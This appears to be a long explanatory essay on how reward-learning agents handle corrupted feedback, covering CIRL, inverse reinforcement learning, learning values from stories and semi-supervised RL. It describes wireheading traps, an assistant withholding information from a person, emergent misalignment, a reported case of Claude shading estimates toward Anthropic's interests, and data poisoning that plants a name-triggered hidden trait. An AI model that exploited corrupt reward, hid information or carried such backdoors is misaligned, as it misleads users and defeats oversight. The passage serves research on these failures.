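If a person in the hall walks to the kitchen rather than the shower, the kitchen's value must be at least as high as the shower's. The action does not reveal either room's exact value, since values of 1 and 0 would produce the same walk as 0.2 and 0.1. It also gives little information about the hall's value, unless staying there was an option. Everitt and colleagues count IRL and CIRL as decoupled feedback because an action gives the robot more information about the relative value of reachable states than about the current state.

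The comparison is between long-run values, not rewards. The person may have entered the hall only to reach the kitchen, and a robot that mistook the hall for a goal would wait there. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study reward functions that contain this mistake. They model such a function as a weighted average of the true reward and the long-run value, and describe a three-state environment in which even a small weight on the long-run value leads to severe misalignment.

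### Observer sets in CIRL

Definition 17 defines a reading as a number or a blank, and a human action supplies neither. Everitt and colleagues draw an arrow wherever the robot can infer something about a state's relative reward. They say they did this only heuristically, and they leave open whether there is a general rule for drawing these arrows or a version of Theorem 19 for CIRL.

With that allowance, a room's observer set consists of the rooms near it, because a CIRL robot sees the human act only in the robot's current state, and that action mainly reflects states a few steps away.

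On an open grid with moves in four directions, 2k² + 2k + 1 tiles lie within k steps of a given tile, counting the tile itself. That is 5 tiles for one step, 13 for two, 25 for three and 41 for four. A 1,000-room house with up to 20 corrupt rooms needs 41 observing states for each room, so human actions would have to be informative about rooms four steps away. If the house has 10,000 rooms and the same proportion may be corrupt, each room needs 401 observing states, and the distance rises to 14 steps. Walls and corners increase these distances.

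When a person sets off for a kitchen 14 rooms away, their first step is some evidence that they value the kitchen, but it also leads towards every other room in the same direction. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 14 steps away has only 23 percent of its full weight, so a reward in a nearer room can easily outweigh it.

A safe state helps only with nearby states. A person's actions in the laboratory show the relative value of the rooms around it, but not of a shower at the other end of the house. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the observer sets will be too small in many settings. They call CIRL a borderline case, with more cross-checking than ordinary reinforcement learning but probably not enough to solve the problem.

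### Example 21: a misread action

Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a CIRL agent goes badly wrong. It has two states, s₁ and s₂. Let s₁ be the kitchen and s₂ the shower. From either room the robot can choose to be in the kitchen or in the shower at the next step, and this always works. It can also choose a third action, w, which leaves the outcome to the person. In the kitchen, w keeps the robot where it is, whatever the person does. In the shower, the person can push the robot towards the kitchen or towards the shower, with these results:

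| Person's action in the shower | Chance that the robot moves to the kitchen | Chance that it stays in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the kitchen | 1 − p | p |
| Push towards the shower | 0.5 − p | 0.5 + p |

The robot does not know p. Whenever it tries w in the shower, it perceives a push towards the shower. It considers two explanations.

| | Hypothesis H1 | Hypothesis H2 |
|---|---|---|
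| Room the person prefers | Kitchen | Shower |
| Is the shower corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| What the person really does | Pushes towards the kitchen | Pushes towards the shower |
| What the robot perceives | Push towards the shower | Push towards the shower |
| Chance of moving to the kitchen | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Under H1 the person wants the robot in the kitchen but succeeds only half the time, and the robot misreads every attempt. Under H2 the person wants it in the shower, but it slips out half the time. The robot perceives the same pushes and makes the same moves in both cases. (The text of the 2017 report describes the shared prediction as a 50 percent chance of moving from s₁ to s₂. The diagram and the two hypotheses put it the other way round, from s₂ to s₁, since the person's action has no effect in s₁. The argument is unaffected.)

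No amount of data can change the robot's confidence that the shower is not corrupt. If it starts at 90 percent, it will still be at 90 percent after a million steps. Given that belief, its best policy is to stay in the shower, which is the worst policy available if H1 is true.

The observation graph explains the failure. The person has no influence in the kitchen, so nothing that happens there is evidence about the value of either room. Both arrows in the graph therefore start in the shower, which gives each room only one observer, but the majority vote needs three when q = 1.

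In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues concede that this trap is much harder to construct than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, where a short circuit is enough, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable. The example's numbers support this. For the probabilities to make sense, p must lie between 0 and 0.5. A real push towards the shower then sends the robot to the kitchen at most half the time, and a misread push towards the kitchen does so at least half the time, so the two explanations coincide only at exactly one half. If p were 0.4 and the shower corrupt, the robot would reach the kitchen 60 percent of the time, and a robot that considered every value of p would work out that it was misreading the person.

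Less effective pushes would make the trap easier to build. If the chances of reaching the kitchen were 1 − p and 0.7 − p, both explanations would fit any observed rate of reaching it between 30 and 70 percent.

An earlier version of the example appeared in a forum post, *CIRL Wireheading*. The post suggests that a robot might do somewhat better if it trusted an estimate only after several sources had supported it, but adds that a cluster of corrupt states that agree with each other could replace the single corrupt state. Under Theorem 19, a cluster of five corrupt rooms requires q to be at least 5, and each room then needs at least 11 observing states, six of them outside the cluster. In CIRL, a room deep inside a large cluster may not have that many, because its observers are its neighbours.

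One reader of the post asked whether the problem would disappear if the robot could go only where the person could take it. The reply was that the robot could end up in the shower by chance, even if it couldn't walk there. The trap requires only that the robot can stay in the shower and that the person's actions in the kitchen give no information about the shower.

### The dispute over CIRL and wireheading

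The example contributed to a debate among safety researchers about wireheading, in which an agent ends up pursuing a falsified signal of its own success. Some argued that CIRL agents are immune because they use what they perceive only as evidence about the true reward, so they gain nothing by corrupting that evidence. Others replied that CIRL agents are as exposed as any other reward learner because they never observe the reward itself, only human actions that depend on it.

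The claim of immunity has some merit. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a CIRL agent is never shown its rewards and may still be unsure at the end of an episode how much reward it has earned. It therefore has no reward signal to inflate, and if it knew that its camera failed in the shower, it would disregard what it saw there.

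But the robot in Example 21 does not know. It has no motive to create false evidence, but it also has no defence against false evidence that it comes across, and it spends its time in the shower just as the reward learner does. It is also no more likely than a reward learner to avoid such a state by luck. The sceptics seem to be right that CIRL does not make an agent safe from corrupt feedback in practice, although calling it "as exposed" as a reward learner is an overstatement because the trap is fragile.

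Even the point about motive holds only with qualifications once the human cannot see everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a version of CIRL in which each player sees only part of the situation. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever choose an action that leaves her less informed than an otherwise equivalent one. They prove that it sometimes would, for three reasons:

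- It may have private information that it can convey only through what it lets her see.
- Hiding something can turn her next choice into a test of her preferences.
- If she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, hiding some of it gives her an easier decision.

A robot that learns from human actions may have an incentive to hide information in order to test a person's preferences. Suppose it wants to know whether someone prefers tea to coffee, and the tea has gone cold. If she can see that, she will take the coffee whatever her taste. If she can't, her choice reveals her taste, but she may end up with a cold drink. Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if she acts optimally or can simply tell the robot what she likes. They call the behaviour interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the robot's policy will be less certain but will not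 form systematically false beliefs. Even so, a person's actions depend on what they can see, which the robot may influence.

### Demonstrations recorded in advance

The unfavourable verdict on CIRL depends on the rule that the robot sees a human action only in the state where it happens. IRL in general has no such rule. Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded paths accepts demonstrations from anywhere, so a robot could watch them all in the laboratory. The laboratory would then be an observing state for every room that the recordings are informative about. If the laboratory were safe, Theorem 19's condition would hold for all those rooms. The longer report applies the verdict to CIRL, but the conference paper by Everitt and colleagues applies it to IRL in general, which seems too harsh for IRL from recordings.

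However, a recording can be wrong even if the robot watches it in a safe place. If the camera in the shower records every push towards the kitchen as a push towards the shower, the robot will see the same error when it watches the recording in the laboratory. The laboratory then gives a wrong reading about the shower, so it is not a safe state under Assumption 12′. Engineers would have to check the equipment in every room where they record. Before the robot learns from the recording, they have time to do this and to ask the demonstrator what she was doing.

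Recordings of human actions also leave gaps in what a robot can learn about reward. In a simulated navigation task by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with two areas of high reward, a demonstrator who only collects reward goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A demonstrator who chooses a path in order to teach passes through both areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations had lower regret. Teaching demonstrations would add arrows to the observation graph that are missing when the demonstrator only collects reward.

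Recent guarantees for learning from unreliable experts use a different limit from q. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) considers a learner that recommends an action in each round and then sees what an expert does. A round is corrupted if the expert's action is worse than the recommendation by the expert's own standard. If these shortfalls add up to at most C over all rounds, the learner's total regret is at most proportional to d + C, where d is the number of dimensions in the expert's standard. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) similarly allows an adversary to flip at most C human judgements.

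Budgets of this kind suit occasional mistakes. A room that always produces a misreading adds to C on every visit, so if the robot keeps returning, the regret bound grows in proportion to time and no longer guarantees that regret per step will fall. The same room counts only once toward the limit q, however often the robot goes there.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if every recording is accurate and every demonstrator acts perfectly, the demonstrations do not fully determine the reward function. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless if the robot only has to act well, but it limits cross-checking. If two rooms supply only comparisons between states, the robot can detect a disagreement about which state is better, but not about how good either state is.

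Other gaps come from the environment. If the cellar is locked, nothing a person does in the house shows how much she would like to be in the cellar. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert whose choices are somewhat random in a particular way, with better actions more likely. They show that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or by experts who discount the future at two different rates, then determine the reward up to a constant. In practice, the robot would need to know that the reward was the same in both sets of demonstrations.

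Variety among demonstrators can also expose spurious correlations in the data. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a training penalty that discourages a reward function from relying on them. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when conditions changed, but the right strength for the penalty depended heavily on the data and the environment.

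### People who act against their own preferences

A robot can perceive an action correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats departures from the best action as random noise will infer that this person likes smoking, and more days of observation will strengthen that inference.

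One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow because tomorrow's money feels like $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because the two feel like $3.23 and $3.44. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues built this into an algorithm that infers preferences and biases together. Their simulated diner walks through a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. A diner who prefers the cafe but does not foresee temptation takes the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in, while one who foresees the temptation takes a longer route. In one test the diner ate donuts two times out of three, but the algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. A version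 that did not model the bias inferred a preference for donuts. The researchers also showed similar walks to 120 people who knew of the diner's earlier visits to the cafe, and these people also favoured explanations involving temptation.

A majority vote over the three meals would have chosen donuts. The error comes from the diner and the donut store, so it recurs wherever the diner passes one, and even a robot with perfect sensors would record it each time. The limit q helps little here because every observing state near a donut store would count as corrupt. A reader of *CIRL Wireheading* argued that an irrational person would have made a better example than a misread action. The reply was that drugs or propaganda could produce much the same trap, but that the post was meant to show that a CIRL agent can fail even with a rational supervisor.

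The algorithm succeeded because its designers had told it which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not have done without some such help. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, and every reward function fits it when combined with a suitable planner. The smoker's behaviour, for example, fits at least three descriptions:

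| What the smoker wants | How the smoker plans |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Always picks the best action |
| Not to smoke | Always picks the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Smokes regardless of any reward |

The mirror-image argument also applies when the robot learns from human behaviour instead of reward readings. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the person's policy as a corrupted version of the ideal policy and derive the same bound on regret from the No Free Lunch theorem. They assume that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so observing from more rooms would not help.

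A robot that prefers simple explanations, measured by the length of a computer program, will favour wrong descriptions of a person or fail to separate them from the right one. It seems absurd that a person would always pick the worst action, but the program describing such a person is short, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code. A realistic account of human biases takes a great deal more. Program length does depend on the programming language, and the true description could be the shortest in a specially designed language, but choosing that language would amount to telling the robot what people are like.

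Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply assumptions about human reasoning that observation cannot provide. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly argue in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the real relationship is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Asking the smoker would not remove the need for such a model, because speaking is also behaviour, and the robot would have to make assumptions about when people say what they want.

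## Learning values from stories

A person's actions give a robot evidence mainly about nearby rooms, but a story can describe a distant room or one that nobody has entered yet. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed that an artificial agent could learn a culture's values by reading its stories. Everitt and colleagues call this approach learning values from stories (LVFS) and list news reports, fairy tales, novels and films among its possible sources.

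Georgia Tech's announcement of the paper (2016) describes a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy, or it could wait in line, talk politely to the pharmacists and pay. If only speed earns reward, the robot will learn to rob the pharmacy. But in people's stories about going to the pharmacy, the customer normally waits and pays, so a robot rewarded for following those stories will learn to do the same.

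### From stories to reward

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, explain how their system, Quixote, turns stories into reward:

1. Many people each write a short account of the same kind of event, in ordinary language and without knowing how the agent's world works. Harrison and Riedl found their writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events. "She joined the queue" and "she stood in line" might form one event. The program discards sentences that fit no group.
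3. It then works out which orders of events the stories allow. The result is a plot graph, and each permitted route through the graph is a plot.
4. Quixote compares every event with the actions available to the agent and deletes events that match none of them.
5. It joins the remaining plots into a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one plot.
6. The agent learns by trial and error, and earns a reward whenever an action takes it to the next event in the tree. The closer the match between action and event, the larger the reward.

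For step 4, Quixote represents every sentence as a vector, or list of numbers, by adding up vectors for its words. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The similarity between an event E and an action A is an average over the event's n sentences:

sim(E, A) = (1/n) · Σ cos(e, A)

Here e is the vector of one sentence, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If an event has three sentences with cosines of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, its similarity to the action is 0.75. The event and the action match if the designers set the threshold at 0.7, but not at 0.8.

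Suppose the pharmacy stories produce a single plot (enter, wait in line, ask for the medicine, pay, leave) and each event earns a reward of 1. A robot that follows the plot earns 5. A robot that enters, grabs the medicine and runs earns 1, because leaving counts only after paying. The tree also prevents loops. Entering a second time earns nothing, so an agent can't keep collecting the same reward the way the boat did with its three targets.

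This works because Harrison and Riedl make the agent's position in the tree part of its state. Standing at the pharmacy door with the medicine is one state if the robot has paid and another if it has not, so the two can have different rewards. The drawback is that the number of states grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in Robbery World, a simulated bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally, the police and 97 possible actions. They first tried two simple rewards without any stories. The first rewarded reaching any ending, and the best sequence was for the police to arrive immediately and arrest John before he had taken any money. The second required John to leave with the money, and he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone. Neither sequence matched the stories, in which John always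 deals with Sally or the police.

### Good and bad characters

Quixote learns how people expect an event to go, which may differ from how it ought to go. In a comment reproduced in a forum post about the 2016 paper, Riedl explained that Quixote merely prefers not to steal after imitating the stories it was given, and has not learned the lesson "do not steal". In Robbery World, the stories are about robberies, so following them means robbing the bank in the usual way.

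A later paper, *Learning Norms from Stories* (Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2019), used *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. The researchers trained several machine learning models on the strip to classify descriptions of situations as normative (in line with society's norms) or non-normative. The character's name supplied the label. They then tested the models on two unrelated tasks with little or no further training. They intended such a model as a prior, a starting view of acceptable behaviour that would complement what an agent learns from watching people.

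These labels suit cross-checking better than Quixote's rewards do. Quixote rewards an action for advancing a particular plot, so a different set of stories could give the same action a different reward. A classifier with only two labels can return exactly the same answer in different rooms, as a majority vote requires. But if a robot uses the same classifier in every room, any mistake the classifier makes about a description will recur wherever that description does.

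Another successor to Quixote, *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), scores whole situations. An agent in a text-based game builds a knowledge graph of its surroundings, a network of things and the relations between them. It builds a second graph from an example story and rewards itself for actions that make the first graph more like the second. But similarity alone does not separate the morally important parts of the story from the incidental details. If the hero of a story about honesty wears a red coat, the coat may count towards the score too.

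### Hearing stories in many rooms

Everitt and colleagues expect LVFS to meet the condition of more than 2q observing states because, they argue, an agent can hear stories in many states and stories can describe any state. Suppose again that up to 20 rooms in a 1,000-room house are corrupt. If the robot can hear stories in 41 rooms, and each of the 41 eventually supplies a story about every room in the house, the robot has enough observers for all 1,000 rewards. These 41 rooms can be anywhere in the house, whereas with human actions each room needed its own 41 observers within a few steps.

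The first premise is plausible. In most places, a robot could listen to a radio, read a book or talk to people, and designers can cheaply add more places where it could do so.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a possible failure in which an LVFS agent finds a state where its story channel conveys only stories about its own greatness. Suppose this happens in the cellar, where the robot learns from every story that whatever it does is worth 1. If it stayed there and believed what it heard, it would be no better off than the robot in the shower. But under Theorem 19 the cellar has only one vote on each room's reward, and 40 ordinary rooms can easily outvote it. An agent that treats stories as evidence also has a reason to leave the cellar and listen elsewhere, because hearing praise does not increase its true reward.

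This defence depends on the robot counting rooms rather than stories. Suppose it hears one story about the shower in each of the 40 ordinary rooms and 500 in the cellar. If it gives every story equal weight, the cellar supplies 500 of the 540 votes. The robot therefore has to record where it heard each story and count all the stories from one room as one vote.

### What a story leaves out

The second premise, that stories can describe any state, is weaker. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) argues that stories may lack the detail needed for sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. A driver describing a journey might mention a near miss at a junction, but would rarely give the angle of the steering wheel or the distance to the car in front at each moment.

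Even simple events can be hard to connect with an agent's world. In Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl obtained 2,936 different plots with a similarity threshold of 0.6, 52 at 0.7 and only 3 at 0.8. As the threshold rises, fewer events match an action, and Quixote deletes the rest. A strict threshold removes most of what the storytellers wrote, so plots that once differed become identical. Lowering the threshold keeps more events, but some may not correspond to the action at all. Whether a story describes a state therefore depends partly on how strictly the designers match words to the agent's world.

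Riedl (2016) points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people write for other people and deliberately leave out whatever they expect their readers to know. A story about a trip to the pharmacy, for example, would not mention that the customer avoided knocking anyone over. Quixote lets the agent choose its own route between one plot event and the next, and rewards that arrive sooner are worth more. Suppose the robot has entered the pharmacy and can reach the line in three steps by walking round the other customers or in one by pushing through them. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Harrison and Riedl used, the five rewards in the plot are worth 3.51 if it walks round and 4.10 if it pushes. A robot that has learned from the stories not to rob the pharmacy therefore still earns more reward by pushing.

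Georgia Tech's announcement mentions punishments as well as rewards, and a punishment for pushing would solve this problem. But the designers would first have to think of it, or find a story in which someone pushes and the others object.

Stories also usually describe a type of situation, whereas Definition 17 requires a reading for one particular state. A story about a family baking a cake is evidence that baking in a kitchen is good. Unless the story mentions gas, it supports an equally high reading for a kitchen with a gas leak. The robot would reach the same false conclusion in all 41 rooms, and the majority vote would confirm it. The informant who overrates the shower produces the same pattern of errors, which violates the assumption that most observing states have no wrong readings.

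More detailed stories would help, but the number of states grows very quickly with the amount of detail. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen affect its value, there are more than a million possible kitchens. Without a safe state, Theorem 19 would require the robot to be able to read each kitchen's reward from more than 2q rooms. In practice the robot would have to learn which facts matter and generalise from the kitchens people have described, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that step.

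### Who chooses the stories

Everitt and colleagues note that designers can introduce systematic errors when they select stories. Leaving the choice to storytellers introduces errors too. Far more people collect prescriptions than rob pharmacies, but only the robberies get into the newspaper. Riedl remarks that all stories interesting enough to tell are in some sense outliers, which makes ordinary patterns hard for a machine to detect.

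As Riedl suggests, a reader can sometimes infer what people normally do from a story about an exception. If a newspaper reports a pharmacy robbery as news, the reader can infer that people normally pay. But this inference requires some knowledge of why people tell stories, just as learning from human actions requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. A learner without that knowledge would take the robbery as an example of what to do in a pharmacy.

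Crowdsourcing avoids the problem by asking people for typical accounts, and children's books often describe routine events such as a visit to the doctor. Both sources have biases. A typical account of a bank robbery still describes a crime, and *Goofus and Gallant* reflects its publisher's view of how children should behave. Other societies may not share that view, and it does not cover most adult decisions. Riedl and Harrison accept that stories convey the values of the culture that produced them, so choosing the stories means choosing whose values the agent will learn. The robot could not remove this bias by listening in more rooms, because the bias is already in the stories it hears.

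### Situations that no one has described

Everitt and Hutter returned to decoupled data in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), a year after the corrupt-reward paper. When the paper came out, a reader objected that such data leaves the problem of induction unsolved. An agent might learn all about human preferences in normal situations, and even hear stories about situations that have never occurred, but still choose badly in one that no one has ever mentioned. On this view, the difficulty lies in both the data and how the agent interprets it.

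In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter take an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. They say most people find this future repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. Many stories present happiness as good, but few storytellers spell out that happy experiences should differ from each other, because in the lives people write about they always do. An agent that had learned from those stories might rate this future very highly. Storytellers leave out what everyone takes for granted, so the agent may misjudge a new situation in which those things are missing.

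The objection is right about the limits of Theorem 19, which assumes that the agent can read the reward of every state. If nobody describes a state, its observer set is empty. But the theorem addresses false readings, and a remedy for those can be useful even if it doesn't help with missing ones. Stories also reduce the number of missing readings. A person can warn a robot about a kitchen fire before one happens, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has to experience a fire to learn its reward. And a robot that knows it has no reading for a state can ask someone about it or avoid it.

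The last of these replies is the weakest, because the robot may not notice that a situation is new. If it matches the kitchen with the gas leak to the kitchens in its stories, it will be confident in a number when it should have none.

A better reply is that learners can generalise well from what they have read. The large language model that drove laps in the toy boat race, for example, must have used its earlier training to work out what the track was for. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans suggests that training a model to behave well in a narrow area may make it behave better in general. But Evans has also found subtle failures in current models. When he asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned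 Google or OpenAI. Good generalisation makes the objection less serious but does not answer it, because nobody can check in advance how a model will judge a new situation.

### Stories in the training of language models

Riedl wrote in 2016 that computers did not reliably understand stories, and a year later Everitt and colleagues expected agents that learn from stories to be harder to build than ordinary reinforcement learners. Language models have since changed this. They are trained on a vast number of stories and can state what a story is meant to teach. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used models such as GPT-4 to automatically extract the values and lessons in narratives.

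Theorem 19 does not show that sound passages in a large body of text will outvote bad ones. It counts the states in which an agent receives its readings, and a language model does not move between states while it reads. Standard training pools the text and adjusts the model to fit all of it, without checking how many independent sources agree. In this respect the model resembles the robot that gave 500 votes to the cellar. If designers could make sure that all the text was correct, they could treat the training process as a safe state and would not need a vote.

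Two papers suggest that the balance of good and bad text in training data poorly predicts what a model learns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training models on artificially generated documents meant to give them certain beliefs did not protect them from emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, here cheating to obtain reward, starts to behave badly in other ways. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even data showing aligned behaviour can make a model misaligned.

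Screening the text does not guarantee safety either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues found earlier. A student language model can acquire a trait from a teacher model by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated, even though a reader would see nothing in the lists connected with the trait. The effect depends on the two models sharing the same base model, so it does not show that ordinary novels are dangerous. But it does show that text can look sound and still change a model's behaviour. When that happens, nobody can establish by reading the text that most of it is sound.

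Clarke and colleagues report a new result that is even harder to reconcile with the idea of a vote. They gave small models training data that carried a hidden trait, in one case a tendency to answer in German. This data had little effect on its own. When they added clean data of the same kind, the model began to answer in German, but only when the user's message contained the name Michael.

In a majority vote, another correct reading can never help the wrong side, but in these experiments the clean examples made the bad ones effective, probably because the model could learn from the contrast when the trait applied. The clean data also kept the model's behaviour normal for other users, so a tester who never used that name would have found nothing wrong. The clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and a large quantity of unrelated clean text might not have the same effect. But developers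 who find that a few bad examples do no harm on their own cannot assume they will stay harmless in a larger, mostly clean collection.

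## Semi-supervised reinforcement learning: careful evaluation from safe states

A robot that learns from stories needs reliable sources in many rooms, because they have to outnumber the corrupt ones. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning (SSRL), the robot can instead learn the true reward from a person who carefully evaluates only some situations. If the robot receives an evaluation in a place where nothing can distort it, it does not need to check that evaluation against others.

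### What the term covers

Researchers have used the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" (SSRL) for several arrangements. Paul Christiano described the idea in an informal essay in 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which he co-authored, drew heavily on it. Both address how much human effort supervision takes. The best measure of how well a robot has cleaned an office might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that after every training run. In SSRL, the agent therefore sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes (complete attempts at the task), although its performance on all of them counts.

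When the agent doesn't receive a detailed evaluation, it can use signals that are easier to obtain. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt does nearly as well. Amodei and colleagues expect such a robot not to hide a mess under the rug, because this would improve the easier signals without improving the detailed evaluation. That is true only if the detailed evaluation includes looking under the rug.

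The agent may see a random subset of the rewards, or it may choose which ones to request. For example, an agent learning an Atari game could request the number of points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for a setting where the agent can measure its reward in some environments, such as an instrumented laboratory, but not in others. Everitt and colleagues base their argument on a different version, in which the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation, which need not be its current one.

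| Version | What the agent can learn | Decoupled feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The reward of the current step, on some steps | No |
| Requested labels | The reward of a step it asks about | Yes, if it has since moved to another state |
| Labelled environments | The reward of the current step, in some environments | No |
| Careful evaluations | The reward of any situation a person evaluates | Yes |

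When labels are given at random, a robot in the shower gets either the reward reading taken there or nothing, so a short circuit misleads it as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. A robot that can ask in the kitchen how well it did in the shower an hour ago is not limited to that reading.

In the version used by Finn and colleagues, states in the unlabelled environments have empty observer sets, which gives some protection against corruption. If designers supply rewards only where they trust the sensor, a short circuit in the shower produces no false reading, because the robot takes no reading there. But the robot has to infer the shower's reward from what it learned elsewhere.

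Finn and colleagues' algorithm makes that inference by treating the agent's own runs in the labelled environments as demonstrations. It applies a form of inverse reinforcement learning to them, then uses the inferred reward to continue training the agent in the unlabelled environments. In one simulation, a cheetah-like robot received a reward when practising jumps over a 0.2-metre wall but not over a 0.5-metre wall. Across a range of heights, it cleared the wall 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a robot trained only on the low wall and 86 percent for one given the true reward for both walls.

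The result depends on Finn and colleagues' assumption that both kinds of environment come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for walls of different heights, but the laboratory may have nothing like a room where water short-circuits the robot's sensor.

### One evaluation from the laboratory

Under Theorem 19, an observation from one safe state is enough to establish a reward. The robot from the earlier example observes a reward of 1 in both the kitchen and the shower and knows that one of these readings is false. Without further information, its worst-case regret is at least 50 over 100 steps.

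Suppose the laboratory is safe and lies ten steps from both rooms. The robot walks there, spends one step asking an engineer about standing in the shower, and hears that it is worth 0. The kitchen must then be worth 1, so the robot walks back to the kitchen and stays there. The detour takes 21 steps, so the robot's regret is at most 21 even over 10,000 steps, whereas a robot that cannot ask may lose 5,000 or more.

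The laboratory's evaluation is correct no matter how many other rooms are corrupt, so designers do not have to estimate q. Even if the other 999 rooms in a 1,000-room house all gave a reading of 1 for the shower, the laboratory's 0 would still be right. The robot also needs only 1,000 readings from the laboratory to evaluate the whole house, whereas a vote with up to 20 corrupt rooms takes 41 readings for each room, or 41,000 in total.

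The robot gets the readings it needs sooner if it can choose which state to ask about. In Definition 17, each reading is about a randomly chosen state, so a robot waiting in the laboratory would need 1,000 steps on average to get a reading about the shower, and about 7,500 to get at least one about every room. If it could choose, it would need one step for the shower and 1,000 for every room.

At three hours each, 1,000 evaluations would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and a realistic environment has far more than 1,000 states. The robot would therefore have to generalise from a limited set of situations, as it would with stories.

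### What makes a state safe

Under Assumption 12′, the laboratory is a safe state only if the robot receives no wrong readings there about the shower, the cellar or anywhere else. This is a high standard, and working sensors in the laboratory are not enough to meet it.

Theorem 19 assumes the laboratory is safe. The robot cannot establish this from the readings, because the same readings could come from a laboratory that inverts every evaluation in a world where the true rewards are reversed. Someone has to certify the laboratory using outside evidence.

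Engineers could check the laboratory's evaluations by inspecting some rooms in person. They would do better to start with the highest-rated rooms than to choose rooms at random, because the robot will seek out the highest-rated ones. If the laboratory is right about 999 rooms and greatly overrates one, a check of 100 random rooms will miss the error nine times out of ten, and the robot may decide to stay in the overrated room. Inspecting the highest-rated rooms first would not reveal an excellent room that the laboratory underrates, but that error only makes the robot miss an opportunity.

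*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes safety certificates, which are evidence that could convince a third party to trust a trained agent. Examples include a score on a secret test held by the third party and a formal proof that a computer can check. A laboratory could use similar evidence. A proof might show that the software always delivers the engineer's answer to the robot unchanged, but it would not show that the engineer had an accurate picture of the shower.

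### When the record comes from the corrupt state

An engineer in the laboratory cannot see the shower, so she has to evaluate it from a description. Suppose the robot brings her a log from its sensors, but water has damaged the sensors, so the log describes a dry room where everything works. The engineer judges in good faith that being in such a room is worth 1, and the robot accepts her answer because it comes from the laboratory.

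Returning to the laboratory protects the robot only if the evaluation does not depend on equipment that fails in the state being evaluated. If such equipment made the record used for the evaluation, the record is already corrupt when it reaches the laboratory, as with a demonstration recorded by a faulty camera. The laboratory is then not a safe state, even if all its own instruments work perfectly.

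A different fault occurs if the engineer has an accurate description and answers 0, but a broken microphone turns her answer into 1. Everitt and colleagues classify such errors in conveying an evaluation as sensory corruption, and Assumption 12′ suits this kind of corruption well.

The engineer may also have an accurate description and a working microphone but mistakenly believe that standing in the shower is good for the robot. Handling this kind of misjudgement requires other assumptions, because moving the robot to a better room does not improve the engineer's judgement.

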